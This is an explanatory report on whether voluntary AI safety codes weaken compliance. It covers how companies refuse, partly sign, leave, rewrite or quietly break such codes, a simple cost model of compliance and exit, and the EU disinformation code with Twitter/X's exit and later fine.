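# Do voluntary AI codes of conduct weaken compliance, and what deters companies from leaving them?

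## What voluntary AI codes are and how companies fall away from them

A voluntary AI code is a written set of commitments about how a company will build, test, protect or release its AI models. Companies choose whether to sign and can leave later. Governments, industry associations and individual companies have all drafted codes. Those with the highest stakes cover frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Companies commonly promise to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, guard it against theft and let outsiders check their controls. People disagree about whether codes that are this easy to join and leave make companies behave more safely or less safely, and about what keeps a company in a code once a promise becomes burdensome.

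Much of the current oversight of frontier models rests on voluntary codes. *Second key update*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists the key findings of an update to the International AI Safety Report, a synthesis of scientific evidence for policymakers. Among them are that twelve companies published their own safety policies for frontier models in 2025 and that outsiders have difficulty verifying the commitments in them. Few jurisdictions have begun to write risk management into law, according to the CADE Project's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. In the United States, the main federal response to a run of AI safety failures has been the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that six companies signed on 29 September 2026. President Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution"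 crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Its first deadlines fall on 31 December, and nobody yet knows what, if anything, will happen to a company that misses them, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

### Four kinds of arrangement

Voluntary arrangements differ mainly in who can change the text and in what still binds a company that leaves. A company can change its own policy without anyone else's agreement, and possibly nothing binds it if it abandons the policy. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is an example of a safety framework, a company's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. Zhu (2026) explains in *Silent Revision* that a framework sets capability thresholds, commits the company to evaluate whether a model has crossed one, and specifies what follows if it has.

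In a pledge to a government, several companies make the same promises, as they did in the White House Accord. The government's involvement gives the pledge some prestige, and officials can ask companies about their progress, but the pledge alone gives officials no power to fine anyone. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, noted that the parties announced no enforcement mechanism and described the pact as a stopgap in place of federal legislation.

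An industry scheme is an arrangement among companies, such as the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers. Its members set the standard and enforce it through reputation, contracts and pressure on one another. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how to govern AI models once they are in use, points out that an industry body can bind its members but not companies that never joined. It also cannot reach a business that runs a model on its own machines, or a developer who retrains a model that anyone can download.

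The fourth arrangement is co-regulation, in which a voluntary code is one accepted way to meet a legal duty. An example is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. The EU's AI Act places duties on every company that offers such models in the EU. Independent experts then draft a code that explains in practical terms how to meet those duties, and the authorities decide whether the code is adequate. A company that signs can point to its adherence as evidence that it obeys the law. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says this means less paperwork and more legal certainty. A company that doesn't sign has to show that it complies in another way, and regulators may scrutinize it more closely, according to *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, an analysis from the drafting period.

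The legal backstop is the duty that applies to a company whether or not it signs a code. It may not cover everything in the code. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* separates two senses of "voluntary" that discussions often conflate: a company chooses whether to sign, and a code may also contain commitments that go beyond the legal minimum. If a signatory leaves such a code, the law still holds it to the minimum, but the company is no longer committed to the rest. Even with a backstop, then, how much safety is lost when a company leaves depends on how many of the important commitments go beyond the legal minimum.

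Arrangements also change from one kind to another. California now requires large developers to publish a safety framework, so a document that companies first wrote voluntarily is now partly a legal filing, though each company still decides most of what goes into its own. The White House Accord refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", which leaves room for a backstop that does not yet exist.

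### Five ways of falling away

A company can refuse to sign a code, sign only parts of it, formally leave it, rewrite its promise, or remain a signatory without doing what it promised. Outsiders can usually spot a refusal, but they can almost never be sure of spotting a quiet failure to comply. The other three fall between these in how easy they are to spot.

A company that never signs a code is an outsider to it. If the organiser publishes a list of signatories, anyone can see who is missing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), for example, names Meta and Chinese AI companies as notable absentees from the EU code. An outsider may still have the same legal duties as a signatory, as Euronews (2025) noted when Meta refused to sign, so its absence from the list is limited evidence of how it behaves.

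It is sometimes unclear which companies have signed a code. On 4 December 2026 the Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit that hosts policy conferences, launched the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible AI development that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III. LaCasse, relying on the BBC, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft had signed. In its own announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), the foundation said only that "participants" from those companies had contributed to the text, and added that the aim was not to prescribe a regulatory system. The announcement doesn't make clear which companies, if any, made a commitment they could later break.

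A company can sign part of a code if the code is divided into separable parts. The EU code has three chapters, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the one on safety and security. The Commission notes this publicly beneath the list of signatories and adds that xAI must show by other means that it meets the law on transparency and copyright. A company gets no legal certainty from a code it declines to sign, as Reuters reported in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). *The AI Act's GPAI Code* gave decent reasons for recommending modular codes: agreement on easy subjects need not wait for the hard ones, and companies could combine the modules that suited them. The same design lets a company pick only the commitments it finds easy to meet, though xAI is not an especially good example, because the chapter it signed covers severe risks.

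A company withdraws from a code by ending its signature, either entirely or for particular commitments. Although this happens on a definite date, the public learns of it only if the company or the organiser announces it. An earlier copy of the European Commission's page on the EU code lists 28 companies that signed in full, and a later copy lists 21. The later copy omits eight little-known companies and adds one, without giving a reason. Those eight may have withdrawn, or the Commission may have removed them because they do not make the kind of model that the code covers. The current list does not show that anything changed, so a reader would notice only by comparing it with an older copy.

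Rewriting the promise matters most for a company's own policy, because the company has no outside body to resign from and can simply publish a new version. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions of companies' frameworks and checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of a revision would have learned of each material change. For 64% of material changes, the reader would not have. That figure includes cases where the company mentioned the general area of a change but not its substance or direction. The company did not mention 30% of material changes even in general terms. Three quarters of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment, and companies were more likely to leave a weakening unidentified (70%) than a strengthening (52%).

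These percentages need some caution because an AI system did the first round of classification and no second person classified the changes independently, although repeated runs agreed closely. Simpler findings are less debatable. Companies replaced nine files with altered text at the same web address or under the same version label, so two readers could hold different documents with the same name. xAI published no account of its four revisions. Anthropic has published marked-up comparisons of old and new text for its recent revisions, and in the one pair that Zhu traced in full, the comparison showed every material change. Companies therefore largely decide whether the public can see a rewrite.

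Even a visible rewrite of a company's commitments can be hard to interpret. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) cautions that a company may simplify its public text while tightening its internal procedures, or the reverse. Some original commitments were probably badly designed, and companies should change them as they learn more. But unless a company explains a change, outsiders have trouble telling whether it is correcting a mistake or weakening its commitment.

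A company can also sign a code and remain a signatory without doing what it promised. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored sixteen companies on the eight commitments in the 2023 White House pledges. The highest score was 83.3% and the lowest 13.3%, a difference that a list of signatories would not show, since all sixteen had signed. Scores were particularly low on the security of model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would want to copy. These low scores are hard to interpret because companies have good reasons not to publish the details of their security, and an outsider who finds no evidence of a safeguard cannot conclude that it is missing.

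The usual way to check compliance is to bring in an outside evaluator. The White House Accord requires each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord*. The EU code also provides for independent evaluation, but *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that the requirement applies only when signatories can find qualified assessors, and there are few of them. Until outside checks become routine, the public mostly learns of non-compliance through leaks, lawsuits and accidents.

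### Membership and effect

A code matters for safety if it changes how its signatories behave. That is easy to confuse with whether it has many signatories, which organisers like to report because a list of famous names is quick to produce.

Suppose, for example, that ten companies build frontier models, and six of them already let outside experts test each model before release. All ten sign a code that promises such tests. A year later, seven companies run them. The code has full membership and 70% compliance, but it has changed the conduct of at most one company, and of none if the seventh had planned to run the tests anyway. A stricter code might have attracted only three signatories and changed what all three did, but it would look less successful if judged by membership.

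Real evidence is harder to interpret because companies choose whether to sign a code. Companies that scored well on the 2023 pledges tended to be early signatories and members of the Frontier Model Forum. The pledge and the forum may have improved their conduct, but it is just as plausible that the companies already most inclined to do the work signed first, in which case the code did not cause the difference in scores. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would want to know what each company did before it signed, and how similar companies that never signed behaved over the same period. Compliance scores from a single point in time don't provide that information.

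When a company leaves a code, an observer can be certain only that the code has lost a member. The company may carry on as before because a law or its customers still require the work. It may also have stopped complying long before it left. A departure does the most damage when the code was the only reason the company kept up the practice, or when other signatories take it as permission to leave too.

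Views on whether voluntary codes weaken compliance fall into roughly three groups. Some hold that they do. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) warns of symbolic gestures that signal safety but deliver little, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that when one laboratory weakens its standards, the market rewards others for following. Others hold that codes build compliance. *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* (2025) finds real changes of practice at the most committed firms, and Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the White House Accord "in many ways a positive step". A third view is that the result depends on the law behind the code, so the same commitment may hold under co-regulation and lapse without it.

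## How light oversight makes it cheap to break or leave a code

A company that has signed a code can comply with it, break it without leaving, or leave. In a simple model, the company chooses whichever option it expects to lose least from. Companies don't always decide this way, but the model helps explain why stricter checks make some comply and others leave.

### The costs of complying, breaking and leaving

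The model has seven quantities. All the costs are in the same units, say millions of dollars a year.

- m is the cost of complying. It covers only work that the code requires and that the company would not otherwise do.
- p_in is the chance that someone catches a signatory breaking the code.
- f_in is the penalty that follows, such as expulsion, a fine or bad publicity.
- a is what an outsider spends on proving by itself that it obeys the law.
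- p_out is the chance that an outsider gets into legal trouble that a signatory would avoid.
- f_out is the cost of that trouble.
- r is the reputation and business that a company loses by being an outsider.

A signatory that breaks the code can expect to pay p_in × f_in, the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it. The price of leaving is a + p_out × f_out + r, the amount an outsider can expect to pay. A signatory therefore complies if m ≤ p_in × f_in. It stays in the code if the smaller of m and p_in × f_in is no more than the price of leaving.

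Suppose complying with a code costs a company 10 and leaving it costs 17 (4 for paperwork, 6 for legal risk and 7 for reputation). A company caught breaking the code loses 50, but the chance of being caught is one in ten, so the expected penalty is 5. The company stays and breaks the code because that costs least. If the organiser then hires more inspectors and the chance of detection rises to three in ten, the expected penalty becomes 15. Complying now costs least, so the company stays and complies.

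If regulators pay little attention to companies outside the code, customers hardly care who has signed, and the penalty for leaving is therefore only 4.5, the company leaves in both cases.

| Expected penalty for breaking the code | Price of leaving | What a company with m = 10 does |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17 | Stays and breaks the code |
| 15 | 17 | Stays and complies |
| 5 | 4.5 | Leaves |
| 15 | 4.5 | Leaves |

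The treatment of outsiders therefore limits how strict a code can be towards its signatories. A company complies only if m exceeds neither the expected penalty nor the price of leaving. If the price of leaving is below m, more inspection can't make the company comply. At a price of 7, for example, raising the expected penalty from 5 to 15 makes a signatory that was breaking the code leave it instead. The list of signatories becomes more accurate, but the company behaves no more safely. Raising only the price of leaving doesn't work either. If that price is 100 and the expected penalty is 5, every company stays, but this one still breaks the code.

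Industry schemes are particularly weak. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, points out that members accept punishment voluntarily and can escape it by leaving. Competition law also prevents members from jointly punishing companies that never joined, and even fines on members may worry the competition authorities. An industry body can improve its inspections, but it can do little to discourage members from leaving beyond making its good name more valuable to them. A government can also change the paperwork and legal risk that companies face if they leave.

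Regulators may treat companies outside a voluntary programme differently even after promising not to. The US Environmental Protection Agency described 33/50, its voluntary programme for cutting toxic emissions, as "enforcement neutral", meaning that companies would get no extra scrutiny for staying out and no relief for joining. But *Green Clubs*, a review of research on voluntary environmental programmes (Potoski and Prakash, 2013), reports that Innes and Sam (2008) found inspection rates rose by 8% for companies outside the programme and fell by 6.6% for participants. The difference is fairly small. If legal risk rose in line with inspections, an 8% increase would add about 0.5 to the price of leaving in the example above.

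Companies can also make the comparison separately for each commitment in a code. Publishing a safety framework is cheap, and anyone can see whether a company has done it. Protecting model weights against a capable thief is expensive and mostly hidden from outsiders, so m is high and p_in is low. The model predicts that companies will break the expensive, hidden commitments first. The low scores for weight security under the 2023 White House pledges fit this prediction, although legitimate secrecy may partly explain them.

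A penalty also deters less if it comes late. *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (Glachant, 2004) analyses agreements that are not legally binding, where the regulator can respond to a breach only by asking for a law. The company compares the cost of complying now with the discounted later cost of the law, including what it would spend on lobbying. Suppose complying costs 10 now and the law would eventually cost 20. If the company values a future dollar at 80 cents, the threat is worth 16 today and the company complies. At 40 cents, the threat is worth only 8 and the company breaks the agreement. A company may even sign with no intention of complying, to postpone the law. AI companies that expect the next year or two to decide their place in the market probably discount heavily, which would make a vague prospect of legislation a poor deterrent.

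### Free riding and adverse selection

Companies often lose little by leaving a code because outsiders benefit from other companies' compliance. Lenox explains that customers, politicians and campaigners usually can't tell which companies in an industry are careful, so they tend to judge the industry as a whole. Careful companies therefore improve the reputation of every company in the industry, including outsiders that free ride by doing none of the work.

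A voluntary scheme can survive free riding. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, give an example with two identical companies, each of which emits 10 units of pollution and earns $100. The regulator wants total emissions to fall from 20 units to 16, and will impose a tax of $4 a unit if the companies don't achieve this voluntarily. If both take part, they share the reduction equally, but if only one does, it has to make the whole reduction. The table gives their profits in dollars, with company A's first.

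| | B takes part | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes part** | 96, 96 | 84, 100 |
| **A stays out** | 100, 84 | 64, 64 |

If B takes part, A earns more by staying out (100 rather than 96). If B stays out, A earns more by taking part (84 rather than 64), because its effort spares it the tax. In the stable outcome, one company does all the work needed to meet the target and the other does none. But if the regulator sets a tougher target, with emissions falling to 12 units, a company acting alone earns 36, the same as it would under the tax needed to reach that target. It then gains nothing by acting alone, and the scheme can fail with both companies outside it.

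This result applies poorly to frontier AI. One factory can make up for another's pollution by cutting its own emissions further, since only the total matters, but extra testing at one AI company doesn't make a rival's untested model safer. A code that half the developers follow may therefore leave much of the danger in place, even if those companies do more than their share.

Adverse selection affects which companies join. Suppose that complying would cost a careful AI company 2, because it already does most of the work. Staying out would cost it 1.5, because it has a good name without the code, so it doesn't sign. Complying would cost a careless company 50, and staying out would cost it 12 because it faces lawsuits and public suspicion. If the expected penalty for breaking the code is 5, which is less than either of those, the careless company signs and ignores its promises. The code then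 attracts the company that most needs to change without changing how it behaves. Researchers have found the same pattern in the chemical industry's safety scheme.

Better checks can reverse this. If the expected penalty rises to 15, the careless company is better off outside, where it pays 12. Its absence may make the code's reputation more valuable, and if that raises the careful company's cost of leaving from 1.5 to 3, the careful company signs. Lenox therefore recommends that schemes monitor their members and expel those that don't comply. Expulsion would also help with moral hazard, the tendency of members to make less effort once membership protects them.

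However, strict checks and demanding standards usually mean fewer members. Potoski and Prakash describe this as a trade-off between what a programme requires and how many companies it can recruit, and they see no single right balance. They also point out that an organiser can change the terms after companies join, either by quietly weakening a standard once the public trusts it or by tightening it once members have spent so much that leaving would be expensive. Fear of a tighter standard may deter companies from joining. One remedy is to make the rules hard to change. The International Organization for Standardization requires approval from two thirds of the members that helped to develop a standard and three quarters of all voting members.

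### How one departure can lead to others

Staying outside a code probably harms a company's reputation less when many other companies are outside it too. If nine of ten companies have signed, journalists will ask the tenth why it hasn't, but nobody is likely to ask when only two have signed. Each departure can therefore make it easier for the next company to leave.

Not counting reputation, a company's gain from leaving is the smaller of m and p_in × f_in, minus both a and p_out × f_out. The company leaves if this gain is greater than r.

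Suppose ten companies have signed a code, and their gains from leaving are 10.5, 9.5, 8.5 and so on down to 1.5. The reputational damage from leaving starts at 10 and falls by 1 with each exit. The company that gains 10.5 leaves, since its gain is greater than the damage. The damage is now 9, so the company that gains 9.5 leaves too. The exits continue in this way until only one company remains. It gains only 1.5 from leaving, but the damage has fallen to 1, so it leaves as well.

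At the start, nine of the ten companies preferred to stay, so an observer who asked them all about their plans might have called the code healthy.

The result is also very sensitive to small differences in gains. If the second company's gain is 8.5 instead of 9.5 and everything else is unchanged, the first company still leaves and the reputational cost still falls to 9. But no remaining company gains more than 8.5, so no others leave. This change lowers the average gain across the ten companies only from 6 to 5.9. A code may therefore be close to collapse without its members or anyone else having a good way to tell.

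The example assumes that each exit reduces the reputational harm from leaving by the same amount, which may not be realistic. Potoski and Prakash give some support for the idea that exits reduce this harm. They argue that each new member makes a programme better known and so makes its name more valuable to the others, which implies that departures make it less valuable. But they add that the effect may weaken as membership grows, because a programme that every company has joined does little to identify the best ones. The first exit from such a code might then hardly reduce the harm. If the harm stayed at 10, the company that gains 9.5 from leaving would remain and the cascade of exits would never start.

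Which company leaves also matters. Lenox suggests that a scheme can survive without small companies but would probably collapse if its leading members left. Suppose that, in the version where only one company left, that company is so prominent that its exit lowers the cost of leaving by 2, to 8. The two companies that gain 8.5 by leaving now do so, and the rest follow. Large American banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, a climate pact, within weeks of one another.

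A legal backstop makes cascades less likely because an outsider faces the same legal costs however many other companies have left. In the original example, adding 0.6 in paperwork for every outsider reduces the largest gain from leaving from 10.5 to 9.9. That is less than the starting reputational damage of 10, so nobody leaves. This protection may weaken if many companies leave together, since an agency with only enough staff to investigate two outsiders can't investigate ten.

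### How codes affect the law behind them

If the prospect of legislation keeps companies in a code, it matters whether the code makes legislation less likely. *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) studies agreements between a regulator and a polluter when legislation is possible. An earlier version, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), shows that a regulator and a single company can always find an agreement that benefits both. The agreement generally cuts more pollution if legislation would be more likely without it. A high enough likelihood can lead to the best possible level of pollution control, but doesn't guarantee it. With several companies, free riding makes an agreement less likely.

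Suppose a law would cost a company 20. If the company thinks the law has a 50% chance of passing, it will accept a voluntary agreement that costs up to 10. If it thinks the chance is 10%, it will accept no more than 2. A weak threat therefore makes a code less demanding even before any company breaks or leaves it. In a later review, *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, Segerson (2018) notes that several scholars expect voluntary approaches to work best when accompanied by a strong regulatory threat.

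Companies can weaken the threat of a law by acting early. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) models a company that makes some improvement on its own before a regulator proposes an agreement. Getting a law passed takes effort, and the regulator makes less effort once the company has fixed part of the problem, because it has less to gain from a law. In the example above, suppose the company takes a step that costs 1 and the chance of a law falls from 50% to 30%. The company now expects to pay 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 1 = 6.7 if it refuses an agreement, so it will reject one that costs 10, which it would have accepted before.

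Fleckinger and Glachant conclude that early voluntary action leaves society worse off if an agreement follows, but better off if the regulator's only option is a law. In a version of their model where the regulator can affect how strict the law is but not how likely it is, early action makes no difference to social welfare. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, which also models activists and boycotts, finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays.

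These results are theoretical and assume that regulators respond to voluntary action in a particular way. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested actual responses in experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials, three groups that often demand regulation. Participants first said how strongly they supported strict measures, such as a government ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. The researchers then described voluntary action by companies and asked about the strict measures again.

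The descriptions varied in how demanding the voluntary standard was, such as 70% or 30% recycled content in plastic containers, and in whether all or only half of the companies in the industry took part. Modest voluntary action reduced support for strict regulation in all three groups, and the effect was strongest when every company took part.

Malhotra (2019) reports simulations in which the side that favoured regulation prevailed in 68% of cases without voluntary action. It prevailed in 16% when all the companies adopted the shallow standard and in 4% when they all adopted the deep one. An industry could thus get about four fifths of the deep standard's political benefit from the shallow one, provided that every company adopted it.

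The percentages describe simulated contests, so they are not estimates of how often real legislatures would drop a bill. Asking people the same question twice may also have encouraged some to change their answers, and opinions about plastic packaging may not be a good guide to opinions about AI. Still, the finding that participation mattered more than substance is worrying for voluntary AI codes, because the easiest way to get every company to sign is to make the code short and undemanding. If such a code also reduces support for legislation, companies have less to lose by leaving, and the code can sustain less compliance.

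Supporters of codes can reply that voluntary commitments make it easier to write laws later, because they show officials which practices are feasible and give legislators something to build on. California's requirement to publish safety frameworks developed this way. A company that already complies also loses little from a law and may gain if its rivals have to bear the same costs. Lenox notes that leading companies may lobby governments to impose an industry standard on everyone, although some competition experts suspect that they really want to drive out cheaper rivals. Potoski and Prakash add that a programme companies set up to avoid regulation may become more serious over time. Some experiments have also found that announcements of corporate action increase, rather than reduce, public support for a matching law.

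Both effects are plausible, and a code can have both, first delaying a law for several years and then supplying its text. The delay is a serious problem if dangerous models arrive in the meantime. A government can reduce that risk by deciding in advance what will happen if the code fails. In Dawson and Segerson's example, the tax follows automatically if the companies miss the target, so signing a promise doesn't remove the threat. If a pledge is open-ended and has no measure of success, the government has to argue for a law from the beginning, while the companies can cite the pledge they signed.

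### What the cost model leaves out

In the model, a company is a single decision-maker that weighs costs, but real companies contain people who disagree, and some of them care about safety for its own sake. A safety team may regard a published commitment as settled and refuse to reopen it when compliance becomes expensive. Potoski and Prakash contrast the cost-based view with a sociological one, in which companies adopt norms from their peers and professional networks and come to see certain conduct as what a responsible company does. On that view, a code with no penalties might still change behaviour.

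Staff can also put pressure on a company in ways an outside inspector can't. Engineers who joined because of its safety promises may resign, refuse to work on a release or tell journalists about a breach. The model can include some of this. p_in rises if employees are likely to report violations. If breaking the code would also cost the company another 6 in departures and lost morale, the total cost of breaking it in the opening example rises from 5 to 11, and complying at 10 becomes cheaper. But the pressure depends on what staff know and whether they can easily find other jobs, and it may fade if the people who care most leave first.

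The cost of complying, m, should fall as a company gains experience. A company that has never tested a model for dangerous abilities has to hire specialists and build the tests, but later rounds should cost less. If m falls from 10 to 4, a company that faces an expected penalty of only 5 starts to comply without stricter enforcement. Potoski and Prakash also mention that some companies, especially small ones, break their commitments because they lack the skills or information to keep them. A larger fine might push such a company out of the code, whereas training or shared tools could help it comply.

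How much these influences matter is an open question. Lenox doubts that informal pressure can keep poor performers out of a scheme, at least based on evidence from the American chemical industry in the early 1990s. Frontier AI companies may differ, since they compete for a small number of researchers, many of whom have strong views about safety. But they also compete to release models quickly, and employees who hold shares have a financial reason to accept fast releases.

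## The EU disinformation code: Twitter's exit and the commitments others dropped

The European Union's code on disinformation is a good test of the cost model. Companies signed it before any law backed it, and the EU then added one. Twitter left publicly, while other companies stayed but dropped many of their commitments. Researchers have also graded the signatories' reports, so there is evidence about compliance as well as membership.

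### How the code worked

The European Commission, the EU's executive, initiated the first version of the code in 2018. *But did they really?* (Mündges and Park, 2024) recounts that reviewers soon complained that the code was vague, had no measurable objectives and lacked independent verification of platforms' claims. In 2021 the Commission published guidance on fixing these problems, and 34 organisations signed a stronger version on 16 June 2022. They included Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter, as well as advertising bodies, campaign groups and fact-checkers.

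The 2022 version had 44 commitments, divided into 128 measures. Most measures came with a list of what a signatory had to report. Under commitment 27, for example, platforms promised to help create an independent body to vet researchers who wanted access to sensitive data. One measure was to help pay for that body, and a platform that accepted the measure had to disclose the funding it provided. The largest services reported every six months.

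No signatory had to accept all of this. Each one listed the measures it considered relevant to its services in a "subscription document" and explained why it left others out. It could drop a measure later by revising the document, giving reasons and discussing the change with a task force that the Commission chairs. Leaving the code is simpler. The preamble, on the Code of Conduct on Disinformation's page *The Code*, has one sentence on how to do it: "A Signatory may withdraw from the Code by notifying the Task-force." The sentence mentions no notice period and doesn't require a company to give reasons, although the company would have to give them for dropping a single measure.

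### Twitter leaves

Twitter had largely stopped complying before it left. The five big platform companies published their first reports under the new version of the code in early 2023, totalling 859 pages. Mündges and Park had two people check, for each measure, whether a company had supplied the information the code required, and grade the answer from 1 (poor) to 3 (good). The two lead researchers settled disagreements. Twitter averaged 1.0, the lowest possible grade, while the other four companies averaged 2.0. Twitter's answers were incomplete on every measure. Many sections of its report were empty, and other passages seemed to be copied from its website.

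EU officials announced in late May 2023 that Twitter was leaving the disinformation code. By then Elon Musk, who had recently bought the company and later renamed it X, had fired most of its legal and policy staff, according to Vander Maelen and Griffin in *Twitter's retreat from the Code of Practice on Disinformation raises a crucial question*. Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the Commission, said she knew the code was voluntary, but that Twitter's exit had attracted attention and officials would now scrutinise the company's compliance with EU law "vigorously and urgently".

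It isn't clear why Twitter left the code. Breaking it carried no legal penalty at the time, so under the cost model Twitter could have stayed and kept filing empty reports. PPC Land's *House committee exposes how EU's DSA targets American political speech* attributes the exit to the code's requirement to use outside fact-checkers, which X does not employ. That explanation is incomplete, because signatories could decline the fact-checking measures, and Google and Microsoft later dropped them all without leaving. Twitter may have expected the code to become stricter, since the Commission already planned to give it legal standing. Musk may also have wanted a public break, a benefit the model leaves out. Or perhaps nobody at the company compared the options, because so few policy staff were left.

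### The law behind the code

The legal backstop is the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online services. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. These companies must regularly assess "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or public health, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide revenue for a breach.

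The Act describes codes as voluntary but connects them to these duties. A platform can cite participation in a code as one of its steps to reduce risk. Once the authorities recognise a code under the Act, independent auditors check every year whether the largest signatories have kept the commitments they accepted. A platform that receives a negative finding has a month to deal with the auditors' recommendations.

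Recital 104 of the Act matters most for withdrawal. If a platform refuses the Commission's invitation to take part in a code "without proper explanations", the Commission may take that into account when deciding whether the platform has broken the Act. A recital is introductory text that guides how a law is interpreted but doesn't create a duty by itself, so staying out of a code is not an offence. Staying out could still make a company's defence harder if its own measures look weak.

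Almost none of this was in force when Twitter left. The Commission had designated Twitter as a very large platform on 25 April 2023, but the duties began only on 28 August. The code did not gain legal standing until 1 July 2025, so it is doubtful whether the recital covered Twitter's exit. Jourová was warning the company about obligations that were still three months away, so leaving then carried fairly little legal risk.

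### Why the Commission fined X

X had not delivered its first risk assessment when its duties under the Digital Services Act began, and the Commission soon sent it questions, on 5 September 2023. In October the Commission asked about X's compliance with ten articles of the Act, and on 18 December it opened formal proceedings. It fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) describes this as the first non-compliance decision under the Act.

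The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) found three breaches by X. The company sold blue checkmarks in a way that misled users about which accounts it had verified. Its public archive of advertisements was hard to search and unreliable. It also obstructed researchers who were entitled to use its public data.

Leaving the code was not one of the three breaches. All three duties also apply to signatories, so a signatory that behaved the same way would have risked the same fine. In the cost model, the €120 million is therefore mainly a penalty for breaking the law, and it counts as a cost of leaving only to the extent that leaving made an investigation more likely.

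Jourová's statement is some evidence that X's exit drew scrutiny. But X had also missed a deadline, dismissed the staff who dealt with regulators and changed the meaning of a familiar safety signal, any of which might have drawn attention by itself. Signing the code didn't protect other companies either. In 2024 the Commission opened proceedings against Meta, partly over disinformation campaigns, and began an enforcement process against Microsoft's Bing. X was the only one of the five big platform companies to leave, and it differed from the other four in so many ways that nobody can tell how much of the scrutiny its exit caused.

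The fine also shows that the law had come to cover some of the same subjects as the code. Two of these were advertising archives and access for researchers, and X still had legal duties on both after it left. The legal position on disinformation itself is less settled. The Commission opened four cases against X in December 2023 and decided three of them in the 2025 decision. Its reasons for opening proceedings included weak measures against "information manipulation", but it has not punished X for that. If it rules on the subject, X may have to show that its own methods work as well as the ones it abandoned.

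The fine is still in dispute. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for correcting the violations (BSS, *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations*, 2026). X has nevertheless asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision, and in September the US Justice Department applied to support X (ABC News, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026). Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee were the first to publish the full decision (Jahangir and Hendrix, *EU Decision Behind €120m Fine on Musk's X Released by US Lawmakers*, 2026). The Republicans called the fine a pretext for censorship, but Jackson and Szóka reject that reading in *How the House Judiciary GOP Misread Europe's €120 million X Decision* (2026).

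### The commitments that others dropped

On 22 January 2025, as the code was about to gain legal standing, the Commission published new subscription documents from Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok. All four had stayed in the code but reduced their commitments.

In *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation*, Democracy Reporting International, a civil society group that has been a signatory since 2023, compared the new documents with those from 2022. It counted the measures that each of the companies' eleven services had accepted, treating four commitments without separate measures as one measure each, for a maximum of 132. The average fell from 76.8 measures to 52.8, a cut of 31%. Adding up the group's figures for each company's services gives these totals.

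| Company | Services | Measures accepted in 2022 | Measures accepted in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | LinkedIn, Bing Search, Microsoft Advertising | 223 | 101 | −55% |
| TikTok | TikTok | 114 | 72 | −37% |
| Google | Search, YouTube, Google Advertising | 216 | 155 | −28% |
| Meta | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger | 292 | 253 | −13% |

The overall figure of 31% probably understates the change, because many measures concern running the code, such as attending the task force, maintaining its website and filing reports, and companies mostly kept those. Without them, the average fell by 44%, from 44.5 measures to 24.8. By 2025, more than half of the measures a typical service had signed up to were administrative.

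Google, Microsoft and TikTok dropped every measure on political advertising, saying they don't allow political advertisements. Democracy Reporting International replied that a ban also needs checking, and that it had found political actors evading TikTok's ban during the Romanian elections. Google said that the fact-checking measures were not "relevant, pertinent, nor practicable" for its services and that it had other tools, which it did not name in its subscription document.

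Microsoft's justification for dropping commitments on LinkedIn looks weakest. It said fact-checking was disproportionate to the service's risks. Yet in its own August 2024 risk assessment, LinkedIn rated election misinformation as likely, its severity as critical and the overall risk as high, and listed work with outside fact-checkers among its remedies. LinkedIn also cited "auditing challenges", saying that terms such as "media literacy" were too vague. Democracy Reporting International responds that the code is more specific than the Act, which auditors have to apply anyway.

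The mention of audits fits the cost model. Until 2025 a company could accept a measure, ignore it and lose little. Annual audits would raise the expected penalty for ignoring a measure, while a company could still lose little by dropping it. The model therefore predicts that companies would drop the measures they were not carrying out. Mündges and Park's grades for the 2023 reports allow a rough check of this prediction.

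| Part of the code | Average grade for 2023 reports (1 to 3) | Change in measures accepted, 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Support for researchers | 1.6 | −52% |
| Support for fact-checkers | 1.7 | −64% |
| Advertising next to disinformation | 1.9 | −38% |
| Tools for users | 1.9 | −33% |
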